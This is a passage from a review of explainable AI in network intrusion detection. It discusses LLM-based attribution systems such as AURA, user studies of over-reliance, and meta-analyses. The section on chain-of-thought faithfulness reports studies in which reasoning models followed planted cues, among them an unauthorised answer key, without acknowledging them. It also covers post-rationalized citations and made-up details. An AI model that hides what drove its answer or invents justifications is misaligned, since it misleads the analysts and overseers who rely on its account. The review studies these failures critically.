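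The human ratings also have weaknesses. The experts saw the name of each narrator. The survey, as described, did not show them the attributions, so their faithfulness scores measure how faithful the text seemed. The 20 explanations covered only benign traffic and the two common attacks. The experts also did not accept or reject alerts, so the ratings cannot show whether the text improves decisions. Testing that would require an experiment with users, such as one comparing a conversational explainer with a dashboard.

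### A language model that consults the classifiers

In other systems, the language model helps make the classification as well as explain it. In *IDS-Agent* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a language model chooses each action in turn. It can prepare the data, run classifiers, retrieve documents and past cases, and combine the results into a label with an explanation. The system's F1 scores for detecting attacks in two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices were 0.97 and 0.75, higher than those of the detectors Li and colleagues compared it with. It also found 61 per cent of attacks of previously unknown types.

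A program that uses a language model to explain an ensemble intrusion detector could report that two classifiers disagreed and list the documents it consulted, and an analyst could check both statements. How the program weighed the classifiers' results is harder to check if the language model settled the disagreement by its own judgment. Averaging scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 always gives 0.7, and anyone can calculate what each score contributed. There is no such calculation for the language model's judgment, so its explanation is a model's account of its own reasoning.

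*MA-IDS* (Islam, Jaimes and Ayesha S., 2026) describes a system that gives an analyst more to inspect. When the system misclassifies a connection, one language model writes a plain-language rule about the mistake and stores it. Another retrieves the relevant rules before it classifies new traffic. The paper reports that the system performs competitively with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and provides a rule-based explanation for every label.

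An analyst can read a retrieved rule and object to it, as with the written rules of the early naval systems. But a language model may not follow a rule in its prompt. To find out whether the rule affected the classification, an engineer can delete it and have the system classify the same connection again.

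## Language models that both attribute an attack and justify the attribution

In a system like IDS-Agent, one language model both chooses the label and writes the reasons for it. Other systems of this design name the group behind a cyber attack, which security analysts call attribution (distinct from feature attribution). A company that blames the wrong group may search its network for the wrong malware, and a government may accuse the wrong country.

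*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to try to identify the advanced persistent threat (APT) behind an attack and to justify the attribution. APTs are skilled groups, often working for a state, that stay hidden in a network for a long time. Analysts refer to many of them by number, such as APT28.

### From the traces of an attack to a name

AURA divides the work among several agents, most of them language models with different prompts:

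1. GPT-4o lists the malware, tools, dates, network addresses and attack techniques in the analyst's material. Techniques have codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue. For example, T1078 stands for the use of valid accounts, such as stolen ones.
2. A rewriting agent makes the analyst's question more precise. It uses a memory of the conversation to replace a phrase such as "this group" with a name such as APT28.
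3. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the passages with the most similar numbers from 2,199 published threat reports.
4. A decision agent judges whether these passages are relevant. If they are not, AURA searches the web.
5. An attribution agent names the most likely group and writes the justification.
6. The memory stores the question, the answer and the justification for later use.

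Retrieval finds passages on the same subject as the question, but these are not necessarily evidence of who carried out the attack. If two groups use the same techniques, a passage about either group will match the question.

Rani and Shukla write the fifth step as two functions:

A = f_attr(Q′, E, C)

J = f_just(A, E, C)

In the equations, A is the chosen group, J the justification, Q′ the rewritten question, E the list of traces and C the retrieved passages. The chosen group is an input to the justification, so the justification supports that group whether or not it is the right one. The rewritten question affects the choice but is not an input to the justification. Suppose an analyst guessed APT28 earlier in the conversation and the rewriting agent put that name into the question. The guess could influence the choice even though the justification cited only traces and passages. However,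 the equations may simplify the program, since Rani and Shukla also describe the agent as producing the choice and the justification at the same time.

### Nineteen reports out of thirty

To test AURA, Rani and Shukla held back 30 threat reports and gave the system only the traces that GPT-4o had extracted from them. They switched off web search so that AURA could not find the published answers. AURA had to choose among more than 150 known groups and also named a country.

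| Model in the attribution agent | Group, first choice | Group, first two choices | Country, first choice | Country, first two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 63.3 per cent corresponds to 19 reports. AURA made three attempts at each report, and Rani and Shukla counted a success if any attempt was right. An analyst who asks only once could therefore see an accuracy anywhere from 21 per cent, if just one of the three attempts was right for each of the 19 reports, to 63 per cent, if all three were right.

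The correct answers apparently come from the reports themselves, so the test measures agreement with the security companies that wrote them. Those companies may have named the wrong group or listed mainly the traces that supported their conclusion.

### What the writing scores measure

Rani and Shukla also scored the justifications:

| Score | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | Sentence length and syllables per word; higher means easier | 27.28 |
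| Type-token ratio | Number of different words divided by number of words | 0.67 |
| Embedding coherence | Similarity of meaning between sentences; 1 is the maximum | 0.33 |
| Perplexity | How hard it is for a language model to predict the words; lower means more fluent | 57.05 |
| GPT-4o's ratings, 1–10 | Fluency | 8.87 |
| | Clarity | 7.03 |
| | Coherence | 8.73 |
| | Informativeness | 8.6 |

The readability score indicates difficult prose, which Rani and Shukla consider suitable for professional analysts. A perplexity of 57 means that the language model's predictions of the next word were on average as uncertain as a choice among 57 equally likely words. Rare malware names raise this figure.

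A text that names the wrong group can score as well as one that names the right group, as with AGIR's fluency score. GPT-4o received only the text, as did the language model that graded ExAI5G's explanations, though it might detect the error from general knowledge.

None of the scores measures whether the stated reasons produced the answer, because an engineer can test that only by changing the input and running the system again.

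Two of AURA's wrong answers show that a well-written justification can accompany a wrong attribution. One test case came from a Trend Micro report about APT28, but AURA ranked APT29 first and APT28 second. Analysts link both groups to Russia. In its justification, AURA cites APT29's usual targets and its use of valid accounts and phishing. It then names APT28 as another possibility, citing valid accounts and brute force (repeatedly guessing passwords). Both groups use valid accounts, so that technique doesn't distinguish them. But AURA mentions brute force only in connection with APT28, and the title of Trend Micro's report includes "brute force". A careful analyst could have used this to question the ranking.

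In the other case, AURA attributed the attack to Kimsuky instead of the Lazarus Group. Analysts link both groups to North Korea. AURA's justification was that Kimsuky attacks South Korean targets, although the same text includes South Korea among Lazarus's targets.

Rani and Shukla count these cases in AURA's favour because the right group came second and the country was correct. That is reasonable for a diplomat who needs only the country, but a network defender would start by looking for the wrong group's tools. Like SPLAIN's sample warning, AURA's justifications do not weigh the evidence, a limitation Rani and Shukla acknowledge.

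### No separate classifier to compare with

When a language model explains a separate detector's output, an engineer can check the explanation against a table of feature attributions. AURA has no separate detector and therefore no such table, and nothing outside its text records how much each trace influenced its attribution of the attack.

An engineer can test whether a trace of an attack affected the attribution by deleting it from the input and running the whole system again. In one case, AURA correctly attributed a campaign against Indian targets to APT36, a group associated with Pakistan. Rani and Shukla write that the evidence that led AURA to this choice included a program called Crimson RAT and web addresses imitating Indian government sites. They do not report deleting either from the input. Such a test would take several runs, because a language model can give different answers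 to the same input.

### Planting a cue

Researchers often test language models' explanations by adding something to the input instead of deleting it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Such experiments date from 2023, and in 2025 a team at Anthropic ran them on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

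Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The type of cue also mattered:

| Cue | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
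| A statement that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth cue, a change in the order of the options, produced too few switches to compare. The cue with the lowest rate is the most similar to AURA's memory, which carries earlier attributions into later questions. If the same pattern holds for AURA, its first guess could shape later answers without appearing in the reasons it gives for them.

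These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer relied on the cue. A method that accepted certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, far above the earlier 39 per cent, and Young suggests that more explicit cues partly explain the difference.

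An analyst usually sees a model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where the model had followed the cue. Only the reasoning contained a keyword in 55.4 per cent of cases, and neither text did in another 11.8 per cent, so about two-thirds of the visible answers gave no sign of the cue. This probably overstates the problem for a system like AURA. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for a justification, so some answers may have omitted the cue only because they were short.

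*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the cue, and that naming it proves little because a model may mention the cue only when checking a finished answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a cue acts as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. For example, a colleague's note guessing APT29 might lead the model to look harder for phishing, and the phishing it found might then contribute to the answer. A justification that cited the phishing would be incomplete but not false. The analyst would still want to know about the note, because the colleague's guess is not independent evidence.

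### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence in favour of models' own explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They also argue that cue tests are losing their value because the cues rarely change the newest models' answers.

In their experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

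gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5, the measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Much of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations of GPT-5 models with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The difference is small but consistent across all five model families, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information that other models cannot supply. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

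The questions in the main experiment had two possible answers, and nobody had tampered with the data. AURA chooses among more than 150 groups, some of which try to mislead investigators. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a task in which a model must recognise traces planted to imitate another group's tools. It also tests whether models can identify the evidence that best supports a conclusion, but scores their replies by word overlap with a reference text. A model could therefore score well by writing what an expert would write, regardless of what determined its answer.

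### Evidence that an analyst can check

A justification can be useful to an analyst even if it is not faithful to how the model reached its answer. If it states that the malware contacted a certain address, and the firewall log contains that address, the analyst can confirm the fact and may not need to know what happened inside the model.

This is a good reply for single facts, but an attribution is inferred from many facts. The cited facts can all be true and still not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, as with the wormhole attack that a detector mistook for a blackhole attack.

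The citations may be faulty too. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. They found that up to 57 per cent of citations were post-rationalized, meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) likewise warns that a citation does not show that the document influenced the statement.

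Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model changes its citation when words from its answer are copied into another passage. In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article was still available. Between 9 and 15 per cent of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 per cent did on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search for and find correct answers were no more reliable. All four models were small, and larger ones may do better.

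A faithful citation can also point to a poor source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), language models responded to how methodical a source looked, but gave nearly the same weight to impossible statistics as to valid ones. Letting the models reason first did not help.

To be worth checking, a justification has to name its sources, quote the records it relies on and state what is missing. An invented example might read:

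"The attacker was probably Group A, but possibly Group B. The malware contacted mail-update.example on 3 March (firewall log, line 1182). According to page 6 of a 2025 report, Group A 'registered mail-update.example in January'. Both groups use stolen accounts, so the stolen account found here does not favour either. No logs from before 1 March were available, and nobody has examined the malware file."

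The analyst can use the line number and the page to open the originals, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. The sentence about stolen accounts keeps the analyst from counting shared behaviour as support for Group A. The analyst can use the list of gaps to decide what to look for next. A program could compile part of that list by checking which data it did not receive, without relying on the language model to identify what is missing.

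Such a text can still leave out evidence for Group B. The analyst can ask for the same kind of text about Group B, the runner-up, much as the US Navy's display listed evidence for both hypotheses. This takes time and works only if the analyst opens the sources.

### Can language models supply the evidence?

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two others with extra training on security data. All four are from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do better.

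The models first had to pick out articles worth investigating. The published figures imply that experts had accepted 99 of 488 articles. GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. That left the analysts with 175 articles to discard.

Identifying attack techniques was much harder. Only 28 per cent of the techniques GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found 23 per cent of those the experts had identified. AURA uses GPT-4o for this step. AURA's test reports may have been easier, since security companies often print the ATT&CK codes, but a justification that cites T1078, for example, may still refer to a technique the attacker never used. The models also invented details. One presented the identifier of a software update as the fingerprint of a malicious file.

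The models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who was behind it. A language model with access to the source article graded their texts from 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored 3.46 for accuracy on the cause of an attack and 1.53 on the attacker. For crediting its sources, it scored 3.61 on the cause and 1.14 on the attacker. The o3-mini model scored higher, with 4.63 and 3.66 for accuracy, but its published results on attackers are almost identical to another model's on all six criteria, which suggests a copying error.

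Chen and colleagues also describe a system that adds citations to its drafts, checks technical details against outside databases and sends the result to experts for correction. One expert was impressed that a draft mentioned the blank administrator passwords on many MikroTik devices, which the expert had missed despite reading several articles. In the paper's summary, the researchers claim that the system improved the precision of extracted indicators, such as addresses and file fingerprints, by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5. For attack techniques, precision rose from 28 to 31 per cent with GPT-4o and from 35 to 42 per cent with o3-mini. More than half of the listed techniques were still wrong, so an analyst would need to see the sentence each one was based on to know which to discard.

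## An experiment comparing a conversational explainer with a dashboard

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment on intrusion alerts from drone networks. It compared a conventional dashboard with a conversational explainer, since analysts who doubt a language model's justification may want to question it. The experiment is well suited to testing whether prose helps people reject wrong labels, because it combines a threat detector, a language model's text and separate measures of good and bad reliance.

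Most of the published results are identical to those of an earlier experiment on loan applications, so they cannot count as evidence about drone alerts. The loan experiment does suggest that people who chat with a language model about a prediction give up more of their correct judgments.

### Twenty alerts from a drone network

Nguyen's 57 participants had experience with AI but were not working operators. They reviewed 20 alerts after the incidents, so they did not have to stop an attack in progress. The detector was right on 14 of the alerts, but its confidence did not indicate which ones. Participants therefore had to examine the evidence and could not simply distrust the less confident labels, as many of the reconnaissance robot's teammates had done.

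A control group received no explanations. A second group had a dashboard showing data from the drone and its network traffic, SHAP attributions, and partial dependence plots, which show how the detector's output changes as one input varies. The third group questioned a program based on the language model Llama, which answered in prose using the same evidence. Any difference between the dashboard and the chat should therefore come from the presentation. In the robot experiment, by contrast, the more successful explanation also included data from an additional sensor.

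The table shows the main results, together with the accuracy figures from the loan experiment:

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, drone paper | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, loan paper | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Taken at face value, the results show that chat users kept only 11 per cent of their correct first judgments when the detector was wrong, compared with 29 per cent for dashboard users and 57 per cent for the control group. Their accuracy of 0.71 was barely higher than the 0.70 they would have achieved by accepting every label. Participants rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard, and the difference in trust was also small. A team that relied on these ratings would have had a slight reason to choose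 the chat and would not have seen the drop in RSR.

### Why the statistics do not fit

Nguyen compares the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and calculates a number called H:

H = (N − 1) × share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups

With N = 57 participants, the published H values of 33.66 for agreement and 38.26 for RSR would mean that 60 and 68 per cent of the variation lay between the groups. But if the groups were of equal size, the published means and standard deviations imply only about 16 and 19 per cent, which would give H values of about 9 and 10.5. Ranks behave somewhat differently from raw scores, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

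The standard deviations rule out the possibility that the analysis inflated H by treating each of the 57 participants' 1,140 decisions as a separate participant. A single decision either agrees with the detector or does not, so with an average agreement of 0.74 the standard deviation across single decisions would be 0.44. The published figure is 0.17, which is plausible only for averages over several decisions.

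The H values do fit the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which had 306 online participants and five versions of the interface. The same calculation there gives about 36 for agreement and 38 for RSR. For the three versions that appear in both papers, all 15 standard deviations, all five H values and 13 of the 15 means are identical. Two independent experiments would not produce such a match by chance. Nguyen's reference list does not include the loan paper.

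The only means that differ between the drone paper and the loan paper are the accuracies for the dashboard and the chat. The difference matters because both groups scored above the detector's 0.70 in the drone paper and below it in the loan paper. Yet the H statistic for accuracy is 9.09 in both papers.

Chat users' higher accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Agreement of 0.89 means that they overrode the detector on about 2.2 of the 20 alerts. With an RSR of 0.11, they would have kept a correct first judgment on at most 0.7 of the six wrong labels. The other 1.5 overrides would have rejected correct labels, leaving 14 − 1.5 + 0.7 = 13.2 correct decisions, or 66 per cent. This check is rough, because averages of individual fractions do not combine exactly, and some participants may have accepted a wrong label at first and rejected it later. But these two factors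 would have to explain a large part of the gap between 66 per cent and the reported 71 per cent.

It is unclear which of the figures, if any, came from the 57 participants. Somebody may have mixed up two tables while preparing the paper. Until Nguyen publishes the data or a correction, the table and the conclusion about over-reliance drawn from it cannot be used as evidence about drone alerts.

### Ten loan applications

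He and colleagues gave participants 11 facts about a loan applicant, such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an XGBoost model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right on seven of the ten applications, and people who worked without it in a pilot study were right on about six.

All participants except those in the control group could consult five kinds of explanation:

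- SHAP attributions
- partial dependence plots
- the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction
- the prediction for an application that the participant had edited
- a path through a decision tree

The dashboard had a tab for each kind of explanation. A simple chat program offered the same explanations through buttons and menus. Another version also steered the conversation towards the three facts the participant had named as most important. The last group typed questions to a program based on GPT-4, which selected an explanation and elaborated on it in prose.

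Because only two decisions were possible, the published agreement and accuracy are enough to calculate how often people followed right and wrong predictions:

| Interface | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Average time for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons | 90% | 87% | 52 minutes |
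| Chat about the participant's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 45 minutes |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 87% | 93% | 62 minutes |

The percentages are accurate to within a point or two. Every form of explanation made people follow more of the right predictions, but their use of wrong ones increased more. The group that chatted with GPT-4 followed wrong predictions at least as often as right ones. No group was as accurate as the model alone, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. The fall in RSR was statistically significant. RSR was lower with every explanation interface than without one, and lower with GPT-4 than with the dashboard.

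In the trust questionnaire, participants with the dashboard or one of the two simpler chats rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but ratings of its competence and of trust in general did not differ significantly. The GPT-4 group kept the fewest correct judgments, but it tended to report slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations.

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They have some evidence for this. After each decision, participants named the three facts that had influenced them most, and the researchers compared these with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations, even though the GPT-4 group consulted SHAP more often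 than the simpler chat groups did. Participants who felt they understood the important facts better also tended to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29). But the groups' ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly, so the illusion does not clearly explain why the GPT-4 group did worse than the dashboard group.

A simpler explanation may be that some participants used GPT-4 as a second adviser. The 61 people in this group asked 1,946 questions, about three for each decision, and some asked whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If GPT-4 answered by repeating the model's prediction, they may have mistaken this for a second, independent opinion. He and colleagues do not report whether accuracy differed between participants who asked such questions and those who did not.

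The experiment has other limits. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the other four, so they did not randomly assign participants between it and the others. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, which makes an individual's RSR very uncertain. The model was highly confident in two of the three. An accurate explanation of a confident error will usually contain strong-looking evidence, so these errors were harder to notice than the robot's, which always came with lower confidence. An enemy who imitates civilian traffic might cause confident errors like these, but an experiment on loans cannot show how a trained analyst would respond to them.

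### Security knowledge and language-model answers

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, asked 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who received explanations reported less trust in the system afterwards and did not perform better. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing how the system separated malicious domains from harmless ones made them doubt it. Such doubt is useful only if it falls mainly on wrong labels, and the unchanged performance does not indicate that it did.

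*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two experiments on answers from language models, both closer to the chat with GPT-4. In one, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers if the text cited sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies. This is another reason not to let a narrator hide contradictions.

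The other experiment tested three ways of reducing over-reliance. Each did so in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also became more reluctant to accept good advice. In some groups, people grew more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the system's advice.

These findings agree with earlier work. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, review experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Explanations seemed to increase reliance on both right and wrong predictions, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. Vasconcelos et al. argue that explanations can still reduce over-reliance in some conditions. One such condition may be that the explanation is easy to use. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation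 Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites evidence that people are more likely to check a prediction against an explanation that is easy to take in. However, fluent prose can be easy to read but hard to check, as with the invented claim that an attacker had guessed a password.

### What the meta-analyses add

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given explanations performed better than people working alone but, in data from 7,706 participants, only slightly better than people who saw just the AI's prediction. Gains tended to be larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias, so the true gain may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature attributions, similar examples, or the changes that would reverse the prediction) made no significant difference.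 Part of the gain may also come from people simply agreeing more with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

The same problem affects the newest and largest meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. It reports each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. But across the 171 results from comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. On average, then, they failed to meet the stricter standard for appropriate reliance, which corresponds to this second comparison.

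Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is the best general evidence in favour of explanations, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. They also report it only for the comparison with people working alone, where people could improve just by agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task was associated with better results in both comparisons. For threat classification, this could mean letting the detector label routine traffic while analysts investigate cases that depend on information it lacks.

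The meta-analysis used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which is unusual. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, but Vaccaro and colleagues call these checks too small to establish how accurate the agents were. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it does not cover many ordinary intrusion detectors, whereas Haag's meta-analysis includes experiments on predictive AI.

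Some experiments do show clear benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on deceptive texts and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, though this could also be because people agreed more often with an accurate program. The reanalysis also estimated that if people used explanations to make full use of the information in the texts, their accuracy could rise by roughly 10 and 15 per cent in the two experiments it covered, compared with seeing the prediction alone. Explanations may therefore be able to help people more than they usually do.

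Two other papers suggest how people might benefit more from explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, and that their value depends on whether they let the person verify the answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that explanations tended to help when people also learned whether their decisions had been right. Only ten of the experiments it examined gave such feedback during the main task. The robot's teammates received it after every building, which may be one reason their results were much better than those for loan applications.

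### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing is meant to get people to examine explanations instead of just receiving them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a checklist, an enforced pause or a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis interrupts a quick judgment and prompts a more careful one.

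Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and so recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

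Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The others faced one of three obstacles. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, decide on their own before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with cognitive forcing |
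|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants were still far less accurate on these questions than people who had no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly in their effects, and neither did the explanations with and without the confidence figure.

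Despite this benefit, overall accuracy did not differ significantly (56 versus 57 per cent). The figures imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right was about 72 per cent with immediate explanations and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing thus seems to have reduced accuracy on the three-quarters of questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled the gain on the rest. An air-defence commander might still accept that loss of accuracy if forcing prevented the shooting down of one airliner.

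Participants also rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), though not as more mentally demanding. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A navy that chose the display its officers preferred could therefore end up with the one they performed worst with when the system was wrong.

Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers pick the right ingredient to remove. When the answer also had to include the best replacement, only high scorers improved significantly. All the groups with AI received explanations, so the experiment does not show whether forcing would work as well without them.

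In the loan experiment, all participants had to decide before they saw the prediction, which is one of the three obstacles that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Those who chatted about their own reasons had a second prompt to reflect, but they still kept only 26 per cent of their correct judgments when the model was wrong. Those who chatted with GPT-4 kept 11 per cent. Deciding first gives people a judgment of their own to defend, but they may still abandon it when given fluent reasons.

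Forcing also assumes that people accept wrong advice because they have not thought about it enough. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that over-reliance may instead come from a wish to avoid responsibility. An officer who expects to be blamed for overriding a "hostile" label has a reason to follow it even after careful thought.

Nguyen proposes a stricter kind of forcing for drone alerts. When the detector's confidence is low, the operator would have to match the chat program's claim to a particular trend in the plots before confirming a countermeasure. Unlike a 30-second wait, this requires the operator to check evidence, but Nguyen did not test it. In Nguyen's set of alerts, the detector's confidence did not indicate whether a label was correct, so a rule that applied only to low-confidence labels would miss confident errors. The check could instead depend on the operator's next action.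 Closing a false alarm about a parked drone might need no check, while forcing down a drone in flight would require the operator to find the evidence in the original data. Even that check would take time, and a 30-second pause would use half the time of an operator who has only a minute.

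## Use in security operations centres and military deployments

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each one needs investigation or can be closed. They often face more alerts than they can handle, many of them false (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026). In an invented example, an analyst who has to clear 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. A compulsory 30-second pause before every decision would take up an hour of that shift.

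Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, asked security professionals how they handle alerts. Analysts compare an alert with logs from firewalls and other security tools, and consider how severe the threat is, how important the affected machine is and whether they have seen the pattern before. Respondents wanted explanations to include confidence scores, links to known attackers, the contribution of each feature and alternative explanations. They preferred charts to long text, but liked the idea of a chatbot. Most had not yet used such tools, so their answers are largely opinions about mock-ups. Some of the 236 responses came from generative AI. The researchers removed those they could identify, but do not state how many responses remained.

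### Ten analysts and two alerts

Eriksson (2022) interviewed ten people from one Norwegian SOC environment for *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo. Most of the interviewees had little experience with AI. A scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment supervised the thesis.

Each interviewee compared two alerts about the same attack, in which somebody probed a computer for ways in. A hand-written rule had produced one alert and a neural network the other. For the network's alert, Eriksson selected the three features with the highest SHAP scores, and a template stated how common their values were in the training data:

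| Reason given in the alert | Normal connections with this value | Attacks with this value |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a rare internet protocol ("ipv6-no" = 0) | 99% | 100% |
| Packet lifetime ("sttl") of 254 | 28% | 99.5% |
| Window size ("swin") of 0 | 28% | 50% |

The text presents the absence of the rare protocol as the most important reason, although almost all normal traffic also lacks it. The SHAP score behind this reason is also suspicious, because a value that nearly every connection shares should get a score close to zero. The program may have attached the score to the wrong feature.

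The packet lifetime is better evidence, but "99.5 per cent of attacks" makes it sound stronger than it is. In the training data, 13,922 attacks and 26,279 normal connections had this value, so only 35 per cent of those connections were attacks. An analyst deciding whether to accept the label needs that percentage, which could have been included in the template using the same data.

All ten interviewees liked the text. Eriksson reports that they especially valued seeing when something had never occurred in legitimate traffic, such as the rare protocol. The version used in the interviews apparently listed this protocol as present. But only seven connections in the training data had used it, and all seven were normal, so the detail that impressed the analysts seems to have been wrong.

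They also complained that they could not tell whether a SHAP score of 0.18 was high or low, and asked for colours or graphs instead. They disliked unexplained abbreviations such as "swin". They wanted to see the network's confidence, earlier analyses of the same kind of alert and examples of similar traffic. Some expected analysts to interpret such alerts very differently, or felt they had little control over the network's decisions.

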